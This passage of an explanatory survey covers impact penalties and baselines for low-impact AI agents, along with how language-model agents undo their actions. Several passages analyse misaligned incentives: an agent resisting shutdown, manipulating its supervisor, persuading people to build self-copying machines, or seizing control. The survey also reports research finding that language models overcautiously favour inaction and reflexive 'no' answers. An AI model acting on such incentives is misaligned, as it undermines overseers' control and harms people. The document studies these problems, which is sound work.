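Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem, and suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, to decide what an agent may undo. The designers mark the goal state and follow the arrows leading out of it. Whatever the goal state causes is a consequence of the task, and the baseline should keep the agent from interfering with it. The agent may offset everything else.

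In the vase world, the goal is to have the vase off the belt. Achieving that goal keeps the vase whole, so the test protects the whole vase. In the shopping example, the goal is to be at the store. The agent gets there by opening the door, and the vase breaks because the door is open, not because the agent is at the store, so the agent may close the door. The test gives the right answer in both cases without requiring the designers to put a value on the vase.

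The method needs a goal state and a correct causal graph, which is easy to draw for a grid world but hard for a house. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open question, although they suggest that causal influence diagrams, which also represent decisions and rewards, could help. They did not build or test an agent that uses the method.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, raises a deeper objection. It describes an extreme case of offsetting, in which an AI system cures cancer and then keeps the worldwide death rate where it would have been without the cure. Designers might try to prevent this by exempting all further consequences of a completed task from the penalty, but the exemption would also cover harmful side effects. For example, if a system painted every car pink using a paint made of tiny self-copying machines,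 it would not be penalized for the machines' continued spread after the cars were pink.

The causal test seems to have the same problem. If the spreading machines are an effect of the goal, the test exempts them from a penalty and also forbids the agent from interfering with them. People want owners to notice their pink cars and do not want the paint to consume the neighbourhood, but both consequences follow from the goal.

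Arbital considers having an agent leave alone only the consequences that nearly every way of doing its task would have. For example, most ways of painting a car lead its owner to notice, while very few lead to an outbreak of machines. But if a typical shutdown of a nuclear power station would release radioactivity, an agent following this rule would allow the release, even though people would want it to prevent one. If no neutral rule works, the article suggests that designers could approve a few expected consequences by hand, such as more people being alive after a cure for cancer, and have the system report any other large effect to its operators.

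### When it is too late to undo

Naiff and Goel point out that reversing a change late can cause severe harm, because people and other agents may have made decisions that depend on it. The discussion so far has not accounted for this effect of timing. Under the inaction baseline, an agent has a reason to reverse its actions as far as it can, regardless of the harm this may do.

A robot might build a footbridge over a stream to carry materials to a site on the other side. If the job takes a week, removing the bridge at the end is good practice. But if it takes five years, a family may have built a house near the bridge and started using it to get to work. Removing the bridge still brings the stream closer to how it would have been without the robot. Measured against that baseline, the family's loss does not count against the robot, because without the robot there would have been no bridge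 to rely on.

The robot now risks causing irreversible harm whether it leaves the bridge or removes it. Leaving it may do lasting damage to the stream, while removing it may cause the family to lose a job or a home that a new bridge would not bring back. When the robot built the bridge, it could have undone its work with little harm, but it gradually lost that option as people came to depend on the result. A reachability measure would not capture this change if it tracked only whether the robot can still take the bridge down.

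Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise between the two inaction baselines. The agent chooses a whole plan for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing over that period. If the period is one day, the robot would close the doors it opened that morning, but it would have no reason to remove a bridge from five years ago, because the bridge is already part of the baseline. Naiff and Goel think that some offsetting over short periods is desirable, and that even undesirable offsetting may do little harm if it happens soon enough.

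The period is hard to choose. An agent with a one-day period ignores a slow leak that will flood the cellar in a week. With a one-year period, it has a reason to reverse changes that people have relied on for months. The right length depends on how quickly damage appears and how quickly people adapt, and both will differ between effects within the same task.

### How agents undo mistakes in practice

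Language-model agents that edit files, send emails and make bookings have made the question practical. Several works from 2026 sort actions by how far an agent can undo them. One of these, *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), distinguishes four kinds of action. Some change nothing, such as reading a file, and some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file. Others have no inverse, but an agent can compensate for them, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email. The fourth kind is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of some data, and an agent can neither reverse it nor compensate for it.

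Zhai and colleagues studied what an agent should undo when a user changes a request partway through. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and cannot be exactly reversed. The agent keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after, and makes a new plan. In one run, when a user replaced an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue, the agent kept eight steps and compensated for one.

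One study compared selective undoing with undoing everything and starting again, in 1,008 runs across several methods with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. Selective undoing scored 3.07 and a full restart scored 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. Selective undoing discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, 14.6 times fewer than the 11.41 discarded by a full restart. Agents that added a new request to their instructions but undid nothing scored 2.78. Some undoing was therefore useful, but a full restart had no clear advantage over selective undoing.

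The user's new request shows which effects are no longer wanted, which a baseline cannot do. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, use harm as the signal instead. They assume that something else has already detected the harm, and ask which way of recovering from it people prefer. In 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans, people favoured quick, narrowly targeted fixes over more thorough ones. They also rated whether each plan would create new harms.

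Li and colleagues then trained a small model on these preferences and used it to choose among plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. On 50 computer tasks, people preferred the resulting recoveries to those of Claude alone 67% of the time. In one task, an agent had posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It deleted the message, checked who had access, shared the file in the right channel and told the people affected. Deleting the message could not make anyone forget what they had read, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is beyond repair. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement about which was better was only slightly above chance.

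Some systems plan how to undo an action before they take it. *POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence before it approves an action, so that a person can inspect it. It also describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that writes compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent and its working environment to an earlier point, while keeping a memory of what went wrong. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a compensating action can itself fail. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that systems able to undo outside effects such as payments are rarer still.

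The harm that Naiff and Goel predicted from late reversal also occurs in these tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. Because the versions differed only in text format, the test shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

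A database test gave a similar result. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent then undid its work by deleting the table, which also deleted the row. The database was exactly as it had been before the agent started, so a measure that compared it with its starting state would have shown no deviation. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their work, a standard undo command removed a colleague's later version from the top of the history and left the agent's own version in place.

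Waghmare and Sufi say that an agent can fully restore something only if it has a complete record of the earlier state and can write that state back without help, and if nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Few actions meet these conditions. Their draft list covers 536 software tools, of which 203 change something. It classes 31 of these as fully restorable and 115 as irreversible. One of the two researchers, working with an AI assistant, reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31, and rated only two of the 150 as fully restorable.

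Labeling each action as reversible or irreversible in advance is not enough, because whether it can be undone depends on what others have done since. Creating a table is easy to undo until someone uses it. Waghmare and Sufi tested safeguards that check for later changes before undoing anything. One of them merges versions of a file. When the agent's edit and another person's later edit were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the file as it was, which protected the later work but also left the agent's mistake in place until a person could decide what to do.

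## Should a low-impact agent prevent harm it did not cause?

Researchers who design low-impact agents disagree about whether these agents should prevent harm they did not cause. Some say that an agent is not responsible for such harm, and that an agent with a general mission to prevent it would change the world a great deal. Others object that even a very cautious agent should be able to warn people that their building is on fire.

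### What happens by default

Krakovna bases her view on the purpose of a baseline. She explains in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, that the comparison with inaction is meant to separate what the agent causes from everything else that happens, such as a customer eating sushi.

In 2020, the forum user adamShimi questioned this in the comments on Krakovna's post about baselines. adamShimi wrote that the baseline is sometimes what ought to happen but sometimes includes the death of a pedestrian, so perhaps an impact measure should also judge the baseline. Krakovna, posting as Vika, answered that the baseline is only meant to represent what happens by default. Designers would usually need human input for each environment to specify what should happen, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

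adamShimi replied that doing nothing feels different when somebody dies as a result. Vika compared doing nothing with never being deployed. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She thought the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain if adamShimi spoke of someone dying while the agent does nothing.

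Changing the word removes the accusation of killing, but the agent could still have saved the person. Most people think that a passer-by who lets a child drown in a shallow pond has done something terrible, even though he did not cause the child to fall in. Vika's comparison with the baseline shows that the death is not an effect of the agent, but it does not show whether the agent should have prevented it. The comparison also works badly for the car in her post, since an agent that nobody deployed would not have been driving toward a pedestrian.

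Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, asked how anyone would know what should happen. adamShimi suggested comparing both options with the current state, because a pedestrian dying is a bigger change than a car slowing down. Turner said he often returned to this idea, but that the same comparison gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now, so letting people switch it off would count as a huge loss of what it could achieve.

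### Floods and earthquakes

Turner had discussed rescues two years earlier, in the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), his post introducing attainable utility. The version in that post gives the agent a penalty budget, measured in units of the penalty for some trivial act, such as making one paperclip. The designers start with a small budget and raise it until the agent does something useful.

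One commenter pointed out that if a natural disaster were about to wipe out humanity, a low-impact agent could not stop it, because that would exceed any small impact budget. Turner agreed that saving humanity is high impact and said it was not a job for a low-impact agent. He thought such an agent would be more useful as a technical adviser that helps people design another system to prevent the disaster.

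The commenter had wanted impact penalties for a different reason, to guard against task rewards that unexpectedly make extreme behaviour worthwhile. Preventing a disaster does not seem to be such behaviour. Turner asked how a measure could distinguish causing disasters from preventing them without a value judgement. The commenter suggested a preference for keeping the world roughly as it used to be. Turner replied that someone would then have to decide which things may change and who may change them.

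The commenter's sharpest objection concerned warnings. If people needed the agent's warning to avert a disaster, giving the warning would have the same impact as averting the disaster. The agent would therefore be allowed to warn them only if it was also allowed to cause the disaster.

This follows from the absolute difference. Suppose a dam is about to fail, and people will open the spillway in time if the agent warns them. If the flood would cut off the agent's power, it might lower the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from 0.6 to 0.2. Warning people would therefore keep the agent's ability at 0.6, compared with a baseline of 0.2. If the agent instead caused a flood when none was coming, its ability would be 0.2, compared with a baseline of 0.6. The absolute difference is 0.4 in both cases. The table also shows a flood that removes the agent's supervisors, which raises its ability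 from 0.6 to 0.9 by leaving it freer to act. The table assumes that every goal changes by the same amount.

| Effect of the flood on the agent | Difference | Penalty for warning | Penalty for causing the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its power | Absolute | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cuts its power | Truncated | 0 | 0.4 |
| Removes its supervisors | Absolute | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Removes its supervisors | Truncated | 0.3 | 0 |

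The truncated difference gives sensible results as long as the flood also harms the agent. When the flood removes the agent's supervisors, it penalizes the agent for saving them but not for drowning them. Neither rule measures the flood's effect on anyone except the agent.

Turner replied that an agent permitted to cause a disaster would still need a reason to cause one. An agent whose task is to protect people from disasters normally gains nothing by causing one. People would also switch it off if it did, and being switched off counts as a large impact under the measure. He added that for this to work, people would have to leave the agent running after it failed to prevent a disaster and switch it off only if it caused one. He expected such agents to prevent disasters as long as their own survival was not at stake.

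The commenter still objected that people add an impact penalty because the task reward might contain a motive nobody noticed, so the penalty should not depend on the absence of one. The threat of being switched off works only if people find out what the agent did, and the commenter thought most machine-learning systems were too opaque for that. The commenter added that an earthquake near San Francisco might disrupt the engineers who supervise the agent, and protecting them would then have a high impact by Turner's measure. Turner accepted this last point and said he had been thinking of a remote, local disaster.

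They also disagreed about accidents that leave the world in a worse state. The commenter wanted the agent to help repair the damage, whereas Turner's stepwise comparison takes the damaged world as the new baseline. Turner argued that an agent that has just made a serious mistake probably has a faulty model of the world, so it should do nothing and let people clean up, because its attempt at a repair may be another mistake. The commenter accepted this for errors in the model, but argued that an agent with a good model can still have bad luck or see an earthquake coming, and that in those cases there is no special reason to distrust its repairs.

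Turner's argument is a good reason to keep a low-impact agent from taking charge of disaster relief, but a much weaker reason to keep it from raising an alarm, since a false alarm usually does less damage than a failed rescue.

### Harm that other people choose

A lot of harm comes from people's decisions, and preventing it can restrict their freedom in a way that preventing an earthquake does not. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner summarizes his earlier argument that a measure based on effects creates one of two bad incentives. An agent held responsible for everything that follows from its actions, including other people's reactions, has a reason to control those people. If their choices don't count against it, it has a reason to get them to do its "dirty work".

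Daniel Filan illustrates both in *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, a collection of scenarios for testing proposed penalties. In one, a system receives a new task from its supervisor each morning. One evening it works out that tomorrow's task will probably be to cause an ice age. It could wait, or it could manipulate the supervisor into asking for something harmless, such as setting the table for lunch. A system held responsible for the consequences of tomorrow's order has a reason to manipulate the supervisor.

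In the opposite scenario, the best way for an agent to achieve its goal is to fill the world with tiny self-copying machines, although making a tasty sandwich would be almost as good. If the penalty ignores what people do, the agent can persuade them to build the machines. Filan writes that every published method he knows of makes the sandwich, but he believes that in their default form they all fail the test with the supervisor. A discussion below the post suggests he may have been too pessimistic about some methods that use a stepwise baseline.

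Filan says that whether it is wrong to manipulate the supervisor depends on whom the designers trust more. If thousands of strangers each have a copy of the system, the designers may not want any of them to be able to order an ice age. If the supervisor speaks for a large group that has agreed on a project to change the climate, the system should not interfere.

An example from Armstrong and Levinstein shows how hard it is to decide which effects a low-impact agent should avoid. The agent cooks breakfast for Charlie, a fickle voter who will decide an election. If it serves apricots, which Charlie would have eaten anyway, he will vote for Alice. If it serves biscuits, which he prefers, he will be in a better mood and vote for Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein think the agent should make biscuits, because that is an ordinary thing for a cook to do. Most impact penalties favour apricots. Filan is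 unsure, because a system allowed to influence many such close decisions could have a great deal of power over the future.

The same choice arises whenever preventing harm means stopping a person. Suppose a household robot sees its owner about to throw away a box of letters that she will probably want back in ten years. The loss would be permanent, and the robot could prevent it by hiding the box. But the letters are hers, and hiding them would take away her ability to decide what happens to them. A rule that tells the robot to prevent irreversible harm needs an exception for decisions that belong to someone else, and measures of reachability contain no information about ownership.

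### When the side effect is good

A penalty that depends only on the size of a change makes sense if most large changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues explain this assumption by dividing an ideal reward into one part for the task and another for the rest of the environment. Designers can usually describe the task, but not everything else. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty for disturbing them is a rough substitute for the second part of the reward.

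It is a poor substitute when the surroundings are about to get worse, or when the agent could easily improve them. The chemical plant that prefers a little toxic waste to a lot of oxygen, and the agent that leaves carbon dioxide in the air although it could remove it at no cost, both come from a measure that counts amounts without asking whether they are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the measure needs some notion of value, and write the deviation in a form that allows for one:

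$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $V_x$ is the value of a state according to some standard $x$, such as one person's preferences, and $w_x$ is the weight of that standard. The function $f$ determines how to treat gains and losses. Relative reachability and attainable utility both have this form, with the agent's own abilities as the standards.

Suppose the standards are instead the preferences of two people in the museum. If the agent breaks the wax seal to stop the leak, the value for the painting's owner is 0.9, compared with 0.2 in the baseline, and the value for the cabinet's owner is 0.4, compared with 0.5 in the baseline. With equal weights, an absolute difference gives a deviation of 0.4 and a truncated difference gives 0.05. If $f$ keeps the sign, the deviation is −0.3, which turns the penalty into a reward of $0.3\lambda$.

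That would give the agent a reason to save the painting and to make every other improvement it could think of. Designers normally raise $\lambda$ to make an agent more cautious, but with this $f$, raising $\lambda$ would make it intervene more. A compromise would be to let gains cancel losses but never reward the agent for a surplus, so that breaking the seal has a deviation of zero. The agent could then save the painting without penalty but would have no reason of its own to do so. It could also ruin one person's painting without penalty if it did enough good for somebody else.

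Somebody also has to supply the values. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers can get these wrong just as they can get the original reward wrong. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure with no information about human values is probably impossible. She cited Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters if the water was special in some way but not if it came from a tap, and that distinction depends on human preferences. She still thought a separate penalty might have an advantage, because people could inspect it more easily than a single reward that combines everything.

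In the discussion under Vika's post, Koen Holtman doubted that counting lost options could tell an agent how to weigh one person against some number of cats or pigeons. Vika hoped that agents could learn much of this by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner replied that he wanted impact measures mainly to stop a powerful AI system from seizing control, which he thought possible without such information. He said that completely preventing ordinary side effects would require it, partly because some losses, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, are too far away to affect what the agent can achieve.

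This explains much of the disagreement about rescues. Failing to close a valve is a small, acceptable drawback if the penalty is meant to keep an agent from seizing power, but it is a defect if the penalty is meant to make the agent behave well around people's belongings.

### Defining harm instead of impact

A designer could replace impact with harm, which already includes a judgement of value. The usual account in philosophy is counterfactual: an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A formal version needs a default action, $\bar a$, to say what "otherwise" means:

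$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; U(\bar a) - U(a)\big)\big]$$

$U(a)$ is how well a person fares if the agent does $a$, and $U(\bar a)$ is how well that person would have fared in the same circumstances under the default. Harm is again a truncated difference, with a person's welfare in place of the agent's abilities. If the default is to do nothing, doing nothing has zero harm, for the same reason that it has no impact.

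A medical example shows how much depends on the default. Out of 100 patients with a disease, 50 would survive without treatment. Drug A saves 30 of the other 50 and harms nobody, so 80 survive. Drug B saves all 50 but kills 10 patients who would have survived untreated, so 90 survive. An agent chooses a drug by taking the survival rate and subtracting $\lambda h$. With $\lambda = 2$, the scores are:

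| Default | Harm of drug A | Harm of drug B | Score of drug A | Score of drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Drug B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

If the default is no treatment, the agent chooses drug A, even though 10 more patients die than under drug B. The 20 who die under drug A would have died without treatment, so their deaths are not harm. If the drugs and patients are the same but the default is drug B, because it is the standard treatment, those 20 would have lived, and choosing drug A harms them.

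Some people would defend the first answer, since a doctor who kills 10 patients to save 20 others has done something a more cautious doctor has not. The definition can express either this view or its opposite, but it cannot help a designer choose between them. Applying it also requires knowing what would have happened to each patient under both drugs, which no trial can measure directly.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define harm relative to a default level of welfare instead of a default action. Roughly, a choice harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused them to be worse off. The choice can be to do nothing. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has harmed her, because death leaves her below the default level. A man who keeps his bicycle has not harmed the neighbour who would have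 liked it as a present, because lacking a free bicycle does not put the neighbour below that level.

With a suitable default, this definition can distinguish the painting case from the sushi case, which no measure of reachability with equal weights could do. The painting's owner can expect to keep an intact painting, so an agent harms him by leaving an ordinary valve open. The customer can expect to eat lunch, so an agent harms her by taking the dish but harms nobody by leaving it on the belt.

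But under this definition, too many robots may be to blame. If twenty robots in the museum could each have closed the valve and none did, all twenty failed to prevent the loss. To blame only the robot in charge of the building, a designer has to decide what each robot could reasonably have been expected to do. That requires specifying what people are entitled to and who has a duty to provide it. And when the valve is behind the wax seal, both choices harm someone. Sorting choices into harmful and harmless ones then doesn't help the agent choose, so it must still compare the sizes of the two losses.

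### The preference for inaction in language models

People tend to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that this bias is stronger in language models than in people. Their paper, *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes four studies.

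In the first study, researchers gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the common good. When the better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, such as a rule against harming someone to help others, the models usually favoured inaction, and did so more strongly than the people.

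A second study, with 474 people, found the same bias and also found that most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about them, which is contradictory advice. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

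Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Their results suggested that fine-tuning produces the biases. One plausible reason is that it often rewards a model for refusing a dangerous request but seldom penalizes it for failing to help someone already in danger.

These answers came from written questions to models that companies have since replaced, so they do not show how often a current agent with tools would let a preventable loss happen. They do give designers a reason to be careful about basing a default on a language model's answer about what people are entitled to expect from an agent, since that answer may already be biased toward doing nothing. Adding an impact penalty to an agent built on such a model could strengthen that bias.

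### Is a warning enough?

Warning a person about a danger seems like a good compromise between intervening and doing nothing, because it leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that when the penalty for side effects is high, an agent could ask its designer for feedback instead of simply subtracting the penalty from its reward.

With an inaction baseline, though, the penalty is high only for things the agent might do. A robot dusting the museum's shelves has no plan to break the seal, so it never calculates a high penalty and never asks. The designers would need a separate trigger for losses that will happen if the agent does nothing, and the starting-state baseline could serve as one. It would also make the agent ask about harmless events, such as someone eating lunch, but asking unnecessarily does less harm than intervening unnecessarily.

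It is also hard to decide how the penalty should treat the consequences of the warning. If the penalty counts them, the agent may keep quiet about the dam for the reasons in the exchange with Turner. If the designers exempt the effects of everything the agent tells people, the agent can persuade people to build the self-copying machines. Exempting only a fixed signal, such as a bell that means "water in the storeroom", leaves less room for manipulation than exempting free conversation, although an agent could still choose when to ring the bell. The agent also needs a reason to give the warning, but a reward for each disaster averted would make further disasters useful to it.

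Even an honest warning helps only if somebody responds in time. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the leak will reach the painting. Losing the painting would cost 100, and breaking the seal would cost 20. If the robot breaks the seal at once, the cost is 20. If it does nothing, the expected cost is 80. If it warns the curator and waits, she will find out whether the danger is real and have the seal broken only if necessary. Let $p$ be the probability that she responds in time. The expected cost is then

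$$0.8\,\big[20p + 100(1-p)\big] = 80 - 64p$$

The warning is better than silence if there is any chance of a response. But it is better than breaking the seal at once only if that chance, $p$, is above about 94%. If the chance of damage is 30% instead of 80%, $p$ only has to be above about 42%.

A robot that can only warn is therefore good enough during opening hours, when the curator is nearby, and for dangers that probably aren't real. If water is already on the floor at three in the morning, the robot will send a warning, but the painting will get wet before anyone arrives.

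## What can replace doing nothing as the reference point?

Designers can compare an agent with a safe routine written by an expert, or with what people would do if nobody deployed the agent. Either comparison captures some, but not all, of the losses that come from waiting. The museum robot can at least stand still without making the leak worse, but doing nothing often does harm when a machine is already moving. For such machines, the noop is a poor reference even for judging what they do.

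### When stopping does the damage

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. At every bend, the noop means not steering, which would crash the car. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it gets no penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

Suppose the agent's average ability to achieve its goals is 0.8 with the car on the road, 0.75 if there is also coffee on the seats, and 0.1 after a crash. If the comparison looks one step ahead, a truncated difference gives no penalty for spilling the coffee, since 0.75 is above the 0.1 that results from doing nothing. Any other damage short of a wreck would also go unpenalized. An absolute difference is worse because it penalizes steering safely round the bend (a deviation of 0.7) more than steering round it and spilling the coffee (0.65). Inaction rollouts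 don't help, because the agent stops steering in both simulated futures, and both end in a wreck.

The inaction baseline avoids this problem if the agent starts in a parked car, because the car stays parked when nobody drives it. Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed. The baseline car then crashes almost at once, and the agent is compared with a wrecked car for the rest of the journey. The same trip could therefore have a strict baseline or a nearly useless one, depending on when the agent takes over.

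Rollouts can also make a safe action look dangerous. When a robot jumps over a ditch, an inaction rollout simulates the take-off and then has the robot do nothing, so it can't prepare to land and falls. In the baseline future, the robot is still standing on the bank. The penalty for jumping therefore includes all the damage from the fall, even though the robot would have landed safely if it had kept acting. The same applies to any action that is safe only if the agent finishes it, such as lifting a vase down from a shelf.

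### Inaction incentives and the choice of λ

In many environments, a small disturbance soon changes almost everything. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and lead to the birth of a different person. Any action then takes the world far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues call the result an inaction incentive. The agent does nothing unless λ is very small, and a λ that small may not deter real damage.

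Unpredictable effects matter less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have them, but if even walking does, the agent can't do its job. Better predictions make the problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics model foresees more of the differences its actions make. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend describing the world in coarser terms. A system that forecasts online sales, for example, needs to know total demand, not what each customer will do. But Lindner and colleagues reply that the weather is a coarse feature too, and that an advanced agent may need to change how it describes the world.

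Inaction incentives also make λ hard to set. Suppose the safe way to do a task earns 1 and a harmful shortcut earns 1.05. In a calm environment, the safe way has a deviation of 0 and the shortcut has a deviation of 0.03, so the agent chooses the safe way whenever λ is above 1.67. In a chaotic environment, acting at all might add 0.5 to both deviations. The agent then does nothing if λ is above 2 and takes the shortcut if λ is below 1.67. A designer who starts with λ at 10 and halves it until the agent acts goes from 2.5, where the agent does nothing, to 1.25, where it takes the shortcut. If the chaos adds 0.7, no value of λ makes the agent choose the safe way.

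Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ in fixed steps can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't. Starting with a high λ also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is not true if the agent is already driving.

### Paying to have fewer options

Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise baseline is time-inconsistent in the case of the car approaching a red light, and his objection applies more widely. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. In his grid example, a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button eight steps away. The penalty uses attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three steps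 of it on the way, and ends seven steps away again.

Suppose the red button is worth 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The robot could get 0.48 from it at the start and 0.73 at the closest point. The stepwise penalties add up to 0.25 on the way in and 0.25 on the way out. If λ is 1 and reaching the blue button is worth 0.4, the robot does better by staying where it is.

Now suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south for 14 turns, without using up a turn. It has to move south to reach the red button, so it can't get there in fewer than 15 turns. Blocking itself lowers what it could get from the button to 0.21, which incurs a single penalty of 0.27. The walk adds no further penalty, because the robot's position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red button. The robot gains 0.13 overall, so it blocks itself and then walks.

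The robot accepts a loss to give up the option of pressing the red button, which it was never going to do. An economist would instead expect a decision-maker to accept a loss to keep options open. Armstrong found the same incentive with the starting-state and inaction baselines. He later traced it to the definition of attainable utility as the best the agent could do, which the agent can change by limiting itself. Replacing the noop would not remove this incentive.

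### Safe routines, the agent's own plan and probabilities

For a car, an expert could write a routine that slows down, pulls over and parks. If this routine is the baseline, the car stops with the coffee still in its cup, so spilling the coffee counts as damage. Lindner and colleagues say that such routines take a long time to write and are not always feasible. They consider designing safe baselines for continuous control, such as driving, an open problem.

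In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) address the similar question of how much to penalize an agent that starts in a state where breaking a safety rule may be inevitable. They limit how much more harm the agent's policy can do than a safe default policy would. An agent that takes over a car too late to avoid a collision is therefore not blamed for it.

Using a routine as the baseline can also penalize waiting. In the museum, an expert could write a baseline that breaks the wax seal whenever water threatens the painting. The comparison state is "seal broken", which an agent can no longer reach once it has let the water ruin the painting. Waiting therefore has a deviation of 1/4 and breaking the seal 0, the reverse of the result with the noop. Following the baseline always has a deviation of 0, so a new baseline only changes which choice gets that score. The expert has to weigh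 the painting against the seal when writing the routine, and can do so only for the emergencies that come to mind.

For the jumping robot, Lindner and colleagues instead suggest using the agent's own policy in the rollout after its action, so that the simulated robot lands safely. Naiff and Goel's proposal to compare whole plans over a fixed period would also work, as long as the period includes the landing.

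An agent's own policy reliably predicts the effects of its actions only if the agent sticks to it. In the shopping example, an agent whose policy is to close the front door incurs no penalty for opening it, because the vase survives in the rollout. With a truncated difference and the same figures as before, the trip is worth 9.9 to this agent and 9.0 to one that plans to leave the door open. Once the agent is outside, though, it again has no reason to close the door, so if it reconsiders at each step, the vase will break. Waiting also still incurs no penalty under this method, because the baseline future uses the noop.

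To deal with chaos, Lindner and colleagues follow Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare probabilities instead of two particular histories. If $A$ is the agent's course of action and $B$ is the baseline's, the designers compare $p(s_t \mid A)$ with $p(s_t \mid B)$, averaging over every disturbance that the agent did not cause. Suppose a robot's walk changes which days it rains next month, but the chance of rain on any given day is 30% either way. The deviation is then zero. If the robot makes a hurricane more likely, the probabilities differ and it incurs a penalty.

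In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this method. It needs a good model of the uncertainty, and the better an agent can predict the weather, the less uncertainty there is to average over. If the baseline is doing nothing, the method also leaves out what is lost by delay.

### Comparing the agent with people

The reference point can also be a person. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning. Most proofs of a limit on how much a learning agent can lose assume that its world regularly resets or contains no traps, meaning mistakes it can't recover from. Kosoy's proof makes neither assumption, because the agent can occasionally hand a decision to an outside adviser.

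In 2021, Kosoy proposed a related standard, that an AI system should not leave things worse than its user would have alone. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. Kosoy's formal version adds up the shortfalls across all the worlds the agent might be in, and doing better than the human in one world does not make up for doing worse in another.

This baseline counts the harm from delay if the person would have acted. If the curator would have closed the valve at ten past nine, an agent that keeps control and lets the water run does worse than the baseline. If the leak starts at three in the morning while the curator is asleep, the painting is lost under the baseline too. Delegating also requires an adviser who avoids traps and can take over in time. A driver who is suddenly handed the wheel halfway round a bend may crash, as the car would if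 the agent did nothing.

When no person is available, designers could use a prediction of what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to such a prediction can fail if the agent is advanced enough. In unfamiliar situations, a predictor can't rule out strange behaviour, so the agent can do things the person never would. They propose the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do" instead. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the problem mattered in practice.

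In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the baseline without the agent also includes everything that people would go on to do. Its value is

$$V^{\emptyset} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^*(S^{\emptyset}_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $S^{\emptyset}_{t+1}$ is the state of the world at step $t+1$ without the agent, $r^*$ is the reward according to the designer's true preferences, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The world without the agent can be very different from the world where the agent takes the noop. If nobody had deployed the agent in the moving car, the human would have kept driving, so an agent that takes the wheel and does nothing falls far below the baseline.

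A simple model shows how much people's continuing work can matter. The state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, and the reward is highest near one square and lowest near another. People have already brought the world fairly close to the best square. Without an agent, they have an 80% chance of bringing it one square closer at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from what people have already achieved and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make.

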